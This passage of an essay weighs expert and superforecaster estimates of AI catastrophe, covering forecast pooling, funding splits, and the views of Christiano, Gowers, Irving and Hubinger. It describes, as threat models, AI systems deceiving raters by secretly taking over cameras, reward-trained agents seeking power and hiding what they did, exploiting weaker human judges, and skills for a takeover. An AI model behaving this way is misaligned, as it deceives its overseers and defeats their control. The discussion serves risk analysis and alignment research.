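Many of the collaboration's questions are due to resolve in 2030, but some from the earlier tournament already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 that had resolved by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts gave 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

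That looks bad for the sceptics, who came mostly from the same superforecasters. But across all 38 questions the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, because the experts made larger errors on some other subjects, such as the cost of green hydrogen. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views of the long-run risks. The four benchmarks all rose with the same generation of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. I would therefore move some way towards the concerned group on the speed of AI progress, and rather less on whether fast progress kills everyone.

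By 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its standing panel, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AI matches top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the panel's next survey, in May and June, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%.

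These answers don't show that superforecasters now agree with the concerned group. One of the sceptics' most informative questions was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of *extinction* by 2100 at 5% or more. An event that kills 50 people is far from extinction. The panel's experts don't represent the concerned group either, since they include economists and people from industry, and nobody chose them for being worried.

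### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

A participant who takes the other group seriously could keep working from her own view while basing her decisions on a compromise estimate. She would then have to choose how to combine the forecasts.

*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. If person *i* gives probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, with weights that add up to one, the pooled probability is

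*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

*Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)).

With equal weights, the linear pool is the average of the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. For the final medians of 20% and 0.12%, the linear pool is 10.06%. The odds are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 58, which makes the logarithmic pool 1.7%.

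The choice matters much less when the forecasts are close together, as the groups' answers to other questions show.

| What AI does | Sceptics | Concerned | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Causes at least one of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
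| Causes at least one of them within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 34.8% |

Linear pooling makes sense for someone who thinks one group has the right probability but doesn't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.06%. The sceptics contribute only 0.06 points of that. If they had said 0.012%, or zero, the answer would still be about 10%. When two groups are far apart, the linear pool is therefore roughly the higher estimate multiplied by its weight, and the sceptics can lower it much only by getting more weight.

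Logarithmic pooling gives a tenfold difference between small probabilities the same weight however small they are. If the sceptics' forecast had been ten times lower, at 0.012%, the pool would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.5%. That is reasonable only if the sceptics can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, which is doubtful. The sceptic who had multiplied their forecast by ten later removed another zero, "with frankly very little in the way of logic." Pooling all 22 final forecasts in this way gives about 1.2%, which would fall by a tenth if one sceptic added a zero to their forecast. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the pool zero.

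Logarithmic pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose both groups see something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The logarithmic pool is then 14.8% in either order, while the linear pool is 36% if they update first and 53% if they pool first. But someone who uses linear pooling can reply that the weights should change too. The concerned group expected this evidence more than the sceptics did, so the chance that it is the group with the right probability rises from 50% to 73%. With those weights, updating first also gives a linear pool of 53%.

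The concerned group moved more than the sceptics during the project, but how much more depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group closed a fifth of the gap between the two groups, while the sceptics closed less than a thousandth. In log-odds, the concerned group closed 5% of the gap and the sceptics 3%.

Hardly any of the 22 participants would recognise either compromise as their own view. One concerned participant ended at 10%, but the next one up was at 17.5%, and nobody was between 2.4% and 9%. The logarithmic pool of 1.7% lies between the two most worried sceptics. The mean of all 22 forecasts is about 12%, which nobody held. The median is 2.2%, halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant, only because the institute recruited eleven people from each side.

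A compromise number can still be right. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin has two heads or two tails should bet on heads at 50%, although neither coin lands heads half the time. But the compromise of 10% doesn't come from a theory that AI is moderately dangerous, so it gives a researcher little help in choosing an experiment. She would do better to work from one group's view and use the pooled figure for bets and policy.

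It is also unclear how much the participants had already hedged. One sceptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, raised a forecast because most people's were higher, and another admitted to "hedging up". Pooling such forecasts counts some opinions twice, as happens with Hinton's adjusted figure.

### Dividing the money instead

A funder who can't decide between two outlooks can give each a share of the budget, and spend that share as someone with that outlook would, instead of averaging the two. In 2016 Open Philanthropy called its version of this *worldview diversification*. It defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs could be about facts, values or how to handle uncertainty.

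Its main argument relied on diminishing returns, with a guess that in some causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If a certain sum does an amount of good *X* under each of nine worldviews and 5*X* under a tenth, giving that sum to each of the ten does 5*X* + 9*X* = 14*X* of good. Giving all ten sums to the best one does only 2 × 5*X* = 10*X*.

Open Philanthropy also imagined people with different values agreeing, before any of them knew who would end up rich, that whoever did would support the others' causes as well. On the same guess about returns, the rich person could give nine tenths of the money to the others' causes and lose only half of what it would have achieved for her own, while the others would gain a great deal.

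Averaging the two groups' forecasts can lead to a different decision from dividing a budget between their outlooks. Suppose a funder can pay for AI safety research or for vaccines. A pound for vaccines does 5 units of good. A pound for safety research does one unit for each percentage point of risk, so 20 units by the concerned group's median and 0.12 by the sceptics'. A funder who averages the two medians gets a risk of 10.06% and gives the whole budget to safety research. A funder who divides the money equally between the two outlooks gives half to each cause.

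With diminishing returns, the two approaches lead to more similar budgets. If the good done rises only with the square root of the money spent, a funder who uses the 10.06% average should put about 80% into safety research and 20% into vaccines. Both approaches then split the budget and differ only in the proportions.

Averaging and fixed shares differ most when the stakes are much higher under one outlook. If the concerned group counts all future generations among the victims of extinction, a pound for safety research might do thousands of times more good than a pound for vaccines, even at a pooled risk of 1%. Averaging would then give safety research nearly everything. Open Philanthropy accepted that its expected-value argument fails if the opportunities under one worldview are orders of magnitude better. Fixed shares limit how much money goes to any one outlook, but in that case the funder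 needs a reason other than expected value to use them.

The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It still diversifies, but its *Worldview Diversification* now calls moral disagreement the most compelling reason to do so, since there may be no common scale for comparing, say, the suffering of animals with the survival of humanity. It sets each worldview's share mainly by how credible it finds that worldview overall, but says it has no precise formula and might choose differently if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

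That argument doesn't apply to the 22 forecasters, because they disagreed mostly about facts and their probabilities are already on a common scale. The case for dividing money between their outlooks has to rest on diminishing returns and on the value of having competent people in place if one outlook turns out to be right. Coefficient Giving's four worldviews centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals, so it doesn't divide its money between believers and sceptics about AI. A sceptic about AI would presumably want most of the budget to go to causes other than AI risk, and a good part of it does, but for different reasons.

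Dividing resources also suits large funders better than individuals. In 2016 Open Philanthropy didn't recommend it even to someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. A researcher has only one career, so she is more like the small donor.

Some decisions can't be divided. A government can't half-license an AI model that one group thinks might end civilisation and the other thinks is almost certainly harmless. It could attach conditions or wait, but it would still need a probability to judge whether either was justified, and someone would have to decide how to combine one group's 20% with the other's 0.12%.

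## Paul Christiano and research that assumes the worst case

A researcher can sometimes avoid combining the two groups' forecasts by looking for a safety method that would work whichever group is right. Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers whose opinions mattered most to the concerned forecasters, set out to find such a method. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he assumed in his research that things could go as badly as is plausible, even though the probabilities of catastrophe he published were well short of certainty.

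### Rejecting any algorithm that could plausibly fail

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano calls an AI system *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this may depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what large neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations. Christiano didn't want to rely on guesses about those facts, so he looked for a method that was competitive with less careful ways of building AI, but for which he couldn't tell any plausible story ending in egregious misalignment.

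He therefore alternated between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. In his first example, an AI predicts what a set of cameras would show under various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video they would like best. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. It finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant fiction, which they rate above anything real. He thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but "far from certain", and that it might take a long time. But the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to reject the algorithm.

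A second proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano replied with a story in which the AI knows what is happening on computers outside the cameras' view, but learned it through a search too large to break into pieces that an assistant could check. A third proposal accepts only models of the world that people can understand. In his first story against it, the AI simulates the world atom by atom. When he filled in the details, he found this was impossible because the computer would have to simulate itself. A milder version, in which the AI thinks in concepts foreign to us, was still plausible, so he went back to improving the proposal.

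Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knew when a story was convincing enough to give up on an algorithm. Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't, so his bar is low. This rule is good for finding weaknesses but would work very badly for forecasting, because a forecaster would have to believe every story she couldn't refute.

Christiano worked this way because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and because a method that survives should be useful whatever future AI looks like. But no method may meet the standard. He put the chance of finding a strategy that seems to meet it at 25–50%, and admitted that his optimism came largely from intuition. Failure might still reveal simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable. He also wanted experimental work to go on in parallel, because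 he thought theory had perhaps a 50% chance of producing no big insights.

Unlike Ellie, who asserts in print a theory she doubts, Christiano never said that his failure stories would come true. He used the worst case only to decide which algorithms to reject. Readers could still misjudge his opinion, however. In an early version of the post, he called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way for AI to fail. Another alignment researcher objected that newcomers would take this to mean it was unlikely, and Christiano changed the wording. He also said that he spent much of his time telling people in machine learning to be more scared.

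The two of them agreed about many of the failure stories but disagreed about how likely they were. Christiano was more hopeful about new alignment techniques, but he said they disagreed more about improvisation. He thought it much more likely that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. So researchers can assume the worst case in their work without committing to a particular probability that it will happen.

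### What he thought the odds were

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure includes the chance that alignment succeeds. He said that if he knew alignment would fail as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value. A 10–20% chance of complete failure would therefore produce about the same expected loss as his estimate.

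In 2023 he published a fuller set of estimates. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but AI that they build later does | 7% |
| AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
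| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's p(doom) could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what "doom" means. Fortune (2023) quoted him from a recent podcast as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and about a 50-50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. These two figures roughly match different rows of the table, so they don't contradict each other. About half of the 46% comes from outcomes other than a takeover.

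Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said they had half a significant figure, and that with no new evidence he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the first row was related to his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one. He also gave perhaps a 50% chance of takeover if there were no policy effort to prevent it, though he thought "no effort" was hard to define.

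Practised debaters drift towards the side they argue for, and a researcher who spends his days devising worst-case scenarios might likewise come to think them more likely. Christiano's estimates show no sign of this, since his 10–20% in 2021 and 22% in 2023 are about the same, given how rough both are. This is weak evidence, because the two numbers measure different things and nobody knows what he would have said if he had spent those two years on other work.

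### A seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit

On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he is a member of the Foundation's board and of its Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on both boards, and Semafor said he was joining the "nonprofit safety team", but the Foundation's announcement is the best authority. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

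The committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Under a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Christiano's view of the danger can therefore affect what the company does, although he is one of several members and the others can argue with him.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. One reason for his concern was that AI may soon do all the work of AI research, which he thought could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Within six months of that point, algorithms might improve more than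 they had in nearly a decade. The other reason was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents showed that this was more than a theoretical possibility. His case for acting now included a kind of failure that he had accepted for research purposes in 2021 while calling it far from certain.

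In a footnote he estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years, so he must have expected it to rise to nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. He called these figures "all-things-considered". In this debate the phrase often means that a person has allowed for other people's opinions, but Christiano may have meant only that his estimates allowed for efforts to prevent a disaster, as he did when he used the phrase in 2023.

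It is hard to tell how much more worried he had become, because the 22% from 2023 had no date attached and the 15% covers only three years. Much of the change may be in when he expects the danger. Semafor described him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. He did expect fairly gradual development, but he put the chance of irreversibly messing up the future at 46%, which is too high for someone confident that things will turn out well.

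His warnings became stronger in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in control and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. According to the article's subtitle, he says AI will probably kill most of us. That is hard to reconcile with his published numbers, unless the subtitle leaves out the condition that a takeover happens first.

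A week later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Headlines reported this as about 10%, which would be more than double his September figure of 4%. But on a logarithmic scale, 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%, since the halfway point is about 3.2%. He also pointed to new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, so he had probably become more worried, but it is much less clear by how much.

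He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and said the risk of takeover would be significantly above 10% if they took no precautions that slowed them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano could therefore tell one audience 50% and another 10% without changing his mind, as long as the first audience heard that the 50% assumes developers press ahead at full speed.

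In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. This advice doesn't rely on the worst case he assumed in his research. A 10% chance of losing control within a year is a good reason to accept a delay of some months, if the delay would reduce the danger.

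### Choosing a project is already an action

Christiano's career raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to separate a working conviction from an action credence. Choosing a research project is an action. It takes years of someone's life and other people's money, and the right project might prevent a catastrophe. If the action credence governs decisions with consequences, it should govern this one, and then it isn't obvious what the working conviction is for.

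The action credence should indeed govern the choice, but it can recommend working from a premise that the researcher thinks is probably false. Suppose her credence that alignment is very hard is 15%. A neglected project would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if alignment is very hard, and do nothing otherwise. A popular project would cut it by 0.1 points if alignment is *not* very hard, and do nothing if it is. The expected reductions are:

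- neglected project: 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 points
- popular project: 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 points

The neglected project wins easily. If *p* is her credence that alignment is very hard, it wins whenever

2*p* > 0.1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 4.8%. A colleague whose credence is 50% should make the same choice, so the two have no need to settle their disagreement before working together. Someone at 2% should choose the popular project, which would be worth 0.098 points to the other's 0.04. As with Ellie's moths and Kitcher's chemists, much of the case for the unlikely premise comes from how few people are working on it.

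Once she has chosen the research, she assumes that alignment is very hard and rejects any algorithm that would fail in that case. Her 15% doesn't affect this test, just as Christiano didn't need to think his failure stories were likely. He seems to have chosen the research itself based on its chance of success, writing that 25–50% was high enough for him to be very excited to gamble on it.

She could choose badly if she also used the premise to decide what to work on. Assuming that alignment is very hard, she would value the neglected project at 2 points instead of 0.30. That does no harm while the popular project is the only alternative. But suppose a government offers her a job in which she could cut the risk by half a point whether or not alignment is hard. The premise would lead her to turn the job down, but she should take it, because it is worth more than the research by her credence.

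Side effects can also reverse the choice. Imagine that the neglected project would publicise a technique that raises the risk by 0.3 points if alignment isn't very hard. Its expected value falls to

0.30 − 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.045 points,

and the popular project is now better. She can't see this harm from inside her premise, because all of it happens in the cases that the premise rules out.

The chance of success also matters. If the neglected project achieves its 2 points only when it succeeds, a 50% chance of success cuts its value to 0.15 points, which still makes it the better choice, but a 25% chance cuts it to 0.075, which does not. Christiano's range for his own research's chance of success was wide enough to allow either result in this example, although his failures could still have been useful. By November 2026 he thought that no single existing approach had better than even odds of letting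 people control a superintelligence, so his research had not yet succeeded.

### The bet that loses 35 cents either way

A researcher who held two credences that alignment is very hard, say 50% at work and 15% at home, could be led into a guaranteed loss. At work she would pay 50 cents for a bet that pays one dollar if alignment is very hard, and at home she would sell it for 15 cents, losing 35 cents whatever happens. Anyone who knew both credences could offer her these trades without knowing anything about AI.

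Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this kind of argument in the 1920s and 1930s to show that degrees of confidence should obey the rules of probability. Even if she never bets, she can lose through her ordinary choices. Suppose her credence is 15% in the laboratory and 3% at home, and the neglected project is the better choice only above 4.8%. In the laboratory she would give up a week to switch to that project, and at home she would give up another week to switch back, so she could spend a year switching and finish neither project.

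Someone who has one credence and accepts a premise avoids this, because accepting a claim doesn't commit her to a price for a bet on it. If a colleague in the laboratory offers her a bet that alignment is very hard, she should pay up to 15 cents for it, as she would at home. In the laboratory, she can say how likely other things are *if* the premise is true.

Suppose she thinks a certain safeguard would have an 80% chance of failing if alignment is very hard and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her overall credence that it fails is

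0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 10% = 20.5%.

She may say 80% at work and 20.5% at home. To bet on the 80%, she would need a bet with a condition attached, in which she gets her stake back if alignment turns out not to be very hard. If she buys that bet for 80 cents and sells an ordinary one-dollar bet on the safeguard's failure for 20.5 cents, her gains and losses in cents are:

| What happens | Conditional bet | Ordinary bet | Total |
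| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment very hard, safeguard fails | +20 | −79.5 | −59.5 |
| Alignment very hard, safeguard holds | −80 | +20.5 | −59.5 |
| Alignment not very hard, safeguard fails | 0 | −79.5 | −79.5 |
| Alignment not very hard, safeguard holds | 0 | +20.5 | +20.5 |

She comes out ahead in the last case, which she thinks is 76.5% likely, and by her own probabilities she breaks even on average. No combination of bets at these prices guarantees her a loss, because the prices come from a single set of probabilities. Her laboratory and home credences can't both come from one set, since they are different prices for the same bet with no condition to tell them apart. Calling the 50% a "research credence" doesn't help, because she can still lose the 35 cents if she would act on it. If she would never act on it, it isn't her credence, and she should say whether it is a premise or her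 independent impression.

Real people's credences are less consistent than this. If Christiano had bought a bet paying one dollar for 66 cents on a day when he said 66%, then sold it for 33 cents on a day when he said 33%, he would have lost 33 cents for certain. The sensible response is to treat the numbers as a range, buying only below 33 cents and selling only above 66. A range is often enough for choosing research. Every credence between 33% and 66% that alignment is very hard would favour the neglected project, so a researcher whose credence varied that much could choose it without settling on an exact number.

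His increase between September and November 2026 is different because he learned new things in between. Someone who sold a bet at 4 cents and bought it back at 10 would also lose money, but nobody could have planned that trade in September without knowing whether the new evidence would raise or lower his estimate.

### Timothy Gowers joins without a number

Christiano has detailed estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, but his research started from a premise more pessimistic than any of them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, by contrast, agreed in 2026 to help with AI safety research before he had decided how worried to be.

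Jacob Tsimerman had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, when he announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In early September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel.

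Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be. With so much at stake, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question, and he agreed with Tsimerman that mathematicians have suitable training. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.1% of everyone alive).

This calculation uses probabilities, but it doesn't require a settled probability of extinction. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points removes a tenth of it if the risk is 1%, but only a three-hundredth if it is 30%. If mathematicians could instead remove one hundredth of the risk, whatever its size, they would save about eight million lives in expectation at a risk of 10%, and about 82,000 at a risk of 0.1%. Even the smaller number easily justifies some meetings, so Gowers could be right to join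 even if he were unsure of the risk by a factor of a hundred.

Reasoning like this justifies too much. When eight billion lives are at stake, a tiny, invented chance of helping can recommend almost any modest effort, including many that compete for the same time. Gowers needed some reason to take this danger more seriously than others that people have proposed. His reason was that, although he had always worried more about climate change, he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about AI much less. He moved toward their view, as a conciliationist would recommend, but didn't put a number on how far.

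The more someone gives up because of AI risk, the more reliable their estimate of that risk needs to be. Sitting on a panel takes up little of Gowers's time, but Tsimerman gave up the work that had just won him a Fields Medal, so it matters more to him whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%. The difference may matter less than it seems, because he already doubted that his old work had much of a future. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term, but he thinks both are needed.

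Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He compares this avoidance to refusing to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Keeping a separate working conviction wouldn't have protected him from that worry, since an argument good enough to change his impression would probably have changed his action credence too. He started reading about the subject because he had agreed to join the panel.

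## Geoffrey Irving and the number an adviser gives

Gowers could join an advisory panel without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. But a government considering whether to halt AI development will want an estimate, and Geoffrey Irving is the kind of person it would ask. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangers. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligent AI.

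In an October 2026 essay in TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He said he wasn't claiming precision. He used the figure to express his view that several of the most basic debates about AI are still open, and that nobody will settle them until it is too late to change course. He concluded that developers should pause now.

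### Why Irving would not wait for the debates to end

Irving thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he lists four skills an AI system would need in order to kill everyone: hacking into computers and moving between them, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He thinks companies already deliberately train for very similar abilities.

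It is harder to tell whether a system with those skills would use them against people. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Irving said that the reassuring evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He drew a comparison with the board game Go, in which a program that trains long enough against a weak opponent learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained against human judges weaker than itself might likewise learn to exploit their mistakes.

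Irving had this argument in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving was less confident of this, and his later experience at DeepMind did not reassure him. A chatbot there had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. Today's models are far better, but the two men still disagree despite all the evidence since.

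Irving also thinks that developers will learn about some mistakes too late. They notice and fix mistakes that leave a model less capable, but a superintelligent model left misaligned by a mistake may take over before anyone can try again. He illustrated this by supposing that each kind of mistake happens 20% of the time. A company could then survive any number of weak models, but its chance of getting through three superintelligent ones without a takeover would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

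This is a good argument against waiting for agreement, but it doesn't show that the risk is 50%, and open debates alone can't produce that figure. Someone with no idea what will happen might get 50% by dividing her confidence equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. If she instead divided it equally among everyone dying, people surviving under AI control, and people staying in charge, she would put extinction at 33%. Irving's 50% therefore has to come from his views about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will want and how people will respond. A minister also can't tell from the figure whether Irving has already allowed for people like Amodei who disagree with him.

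In his research, Irving does keep his own view separate from the decisions he makes for others. His best guess is that alignment will come from combining three lines of work: getting AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, studying the personas that models pick up in training, and building a theory of how they learn. But Resolution is spreading its effort over six areas, because he thinks nobody knows what will work. TIME reported in 2024 that he thought alignment was solvable, that researchers were making slow progress on it, and that a pause would give them more time.

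In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving defends a mild form of pause, in which one leading company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no rival pauses too. He admitted to 80,000 Hours that slowing down has a downside, since stronger models would do more things better. But he thought businesses had barely begun to use the models they already had, so the economy would keep growing for years without new ones.

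### How the public heard Evan Hubinger's 10%

A month before Irving's essay, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a much lower number that caused far more of a stir. He was defending Jacob Coxon, who had written in his resignation post that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

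Axios reported that many people took the post for a blunder or a marketing stunt, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk called the figure a hunch with a percent sign. She thought its authority came from Hubinger's reputation, since nobody had measured or calculated anything.

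The number also changed as people repeated it. Shendruk changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", as did The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over those ten years, a 10% total would mean about a 3.4% chance before 2030, so the mistake roughly tripled the stated near-term risk. Hubinger's "more than" and "personally" were also easy to leave out. The Irish Times' summary gave the odds of humans still existing by 2030 as almost 90%, as if that were an established figure.

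In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026), Dean Valentine explains why even an accurate quotation can mislead. Among AI researchers, "20%" may mean little more than "unlikely but far from impossible". Other people usually meet probabilities in weather forecasts, opinion polls and surgeons' advice, where somebody has worked them out by a known method, so they assume that an AI expert has done the same. Valentine compares the expert to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of collapse and later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was honest.

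Axios similarly argued that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology inside an AI laboratory, but that passengers wouldn't board Boeing's next aircraft if the company's head of safety gave them those odds of a crash. I think the passengers would be right, because enormous uncertainty about whether a plane will crash is a good reason to stay off it, whatever method produced the 10%. The method does affect how readily they should change their minds when a second engineer says 0.1%.

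Listeners also have to guess why an expert is giving a number. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, points out in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to spare him but no information about the future.

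To avoid vague forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock usually defines the event, sets a deadline and waits. But nobody can score a forecast of extinction if it comes true. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. Harford reports that the project's estimate of the chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

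### The scenario with a year in its title

Readers can also mistake a working picture for a forecast when nobody has stated a probability. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. AI takes over AI research during 2027 in the story, and in one of its two endings AI systems wipe out humanity. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected the story's events to happen.

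The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose someone had given these chances for the arrival of AI that automates AI research:

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The AI is most likely to arrive in 2027 if we have to pick a single year, but there is a 70% chance that it won't arrive by the end of that year, and the median is in 2029. A minister may need a different date. If she will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of being late with new safeguards, she has to finish them by the end of 2026.

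*AI 2027* was useful as a working picture because its scenario was specific enough to check. By the summer of 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They had also kept their models' forecasts separate from their own. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, got a median of December 2028 from the model for the arrival of AI that outperforms the best human programmers. His own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had found. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

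For some time the authors hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down or assumed that it would advance as fast as technically possible. In 2026 they chose the second meaning. This makes a large difference to an official, who wants to know what will happen if she does nothing and so can't use a date that already assumes she will act.

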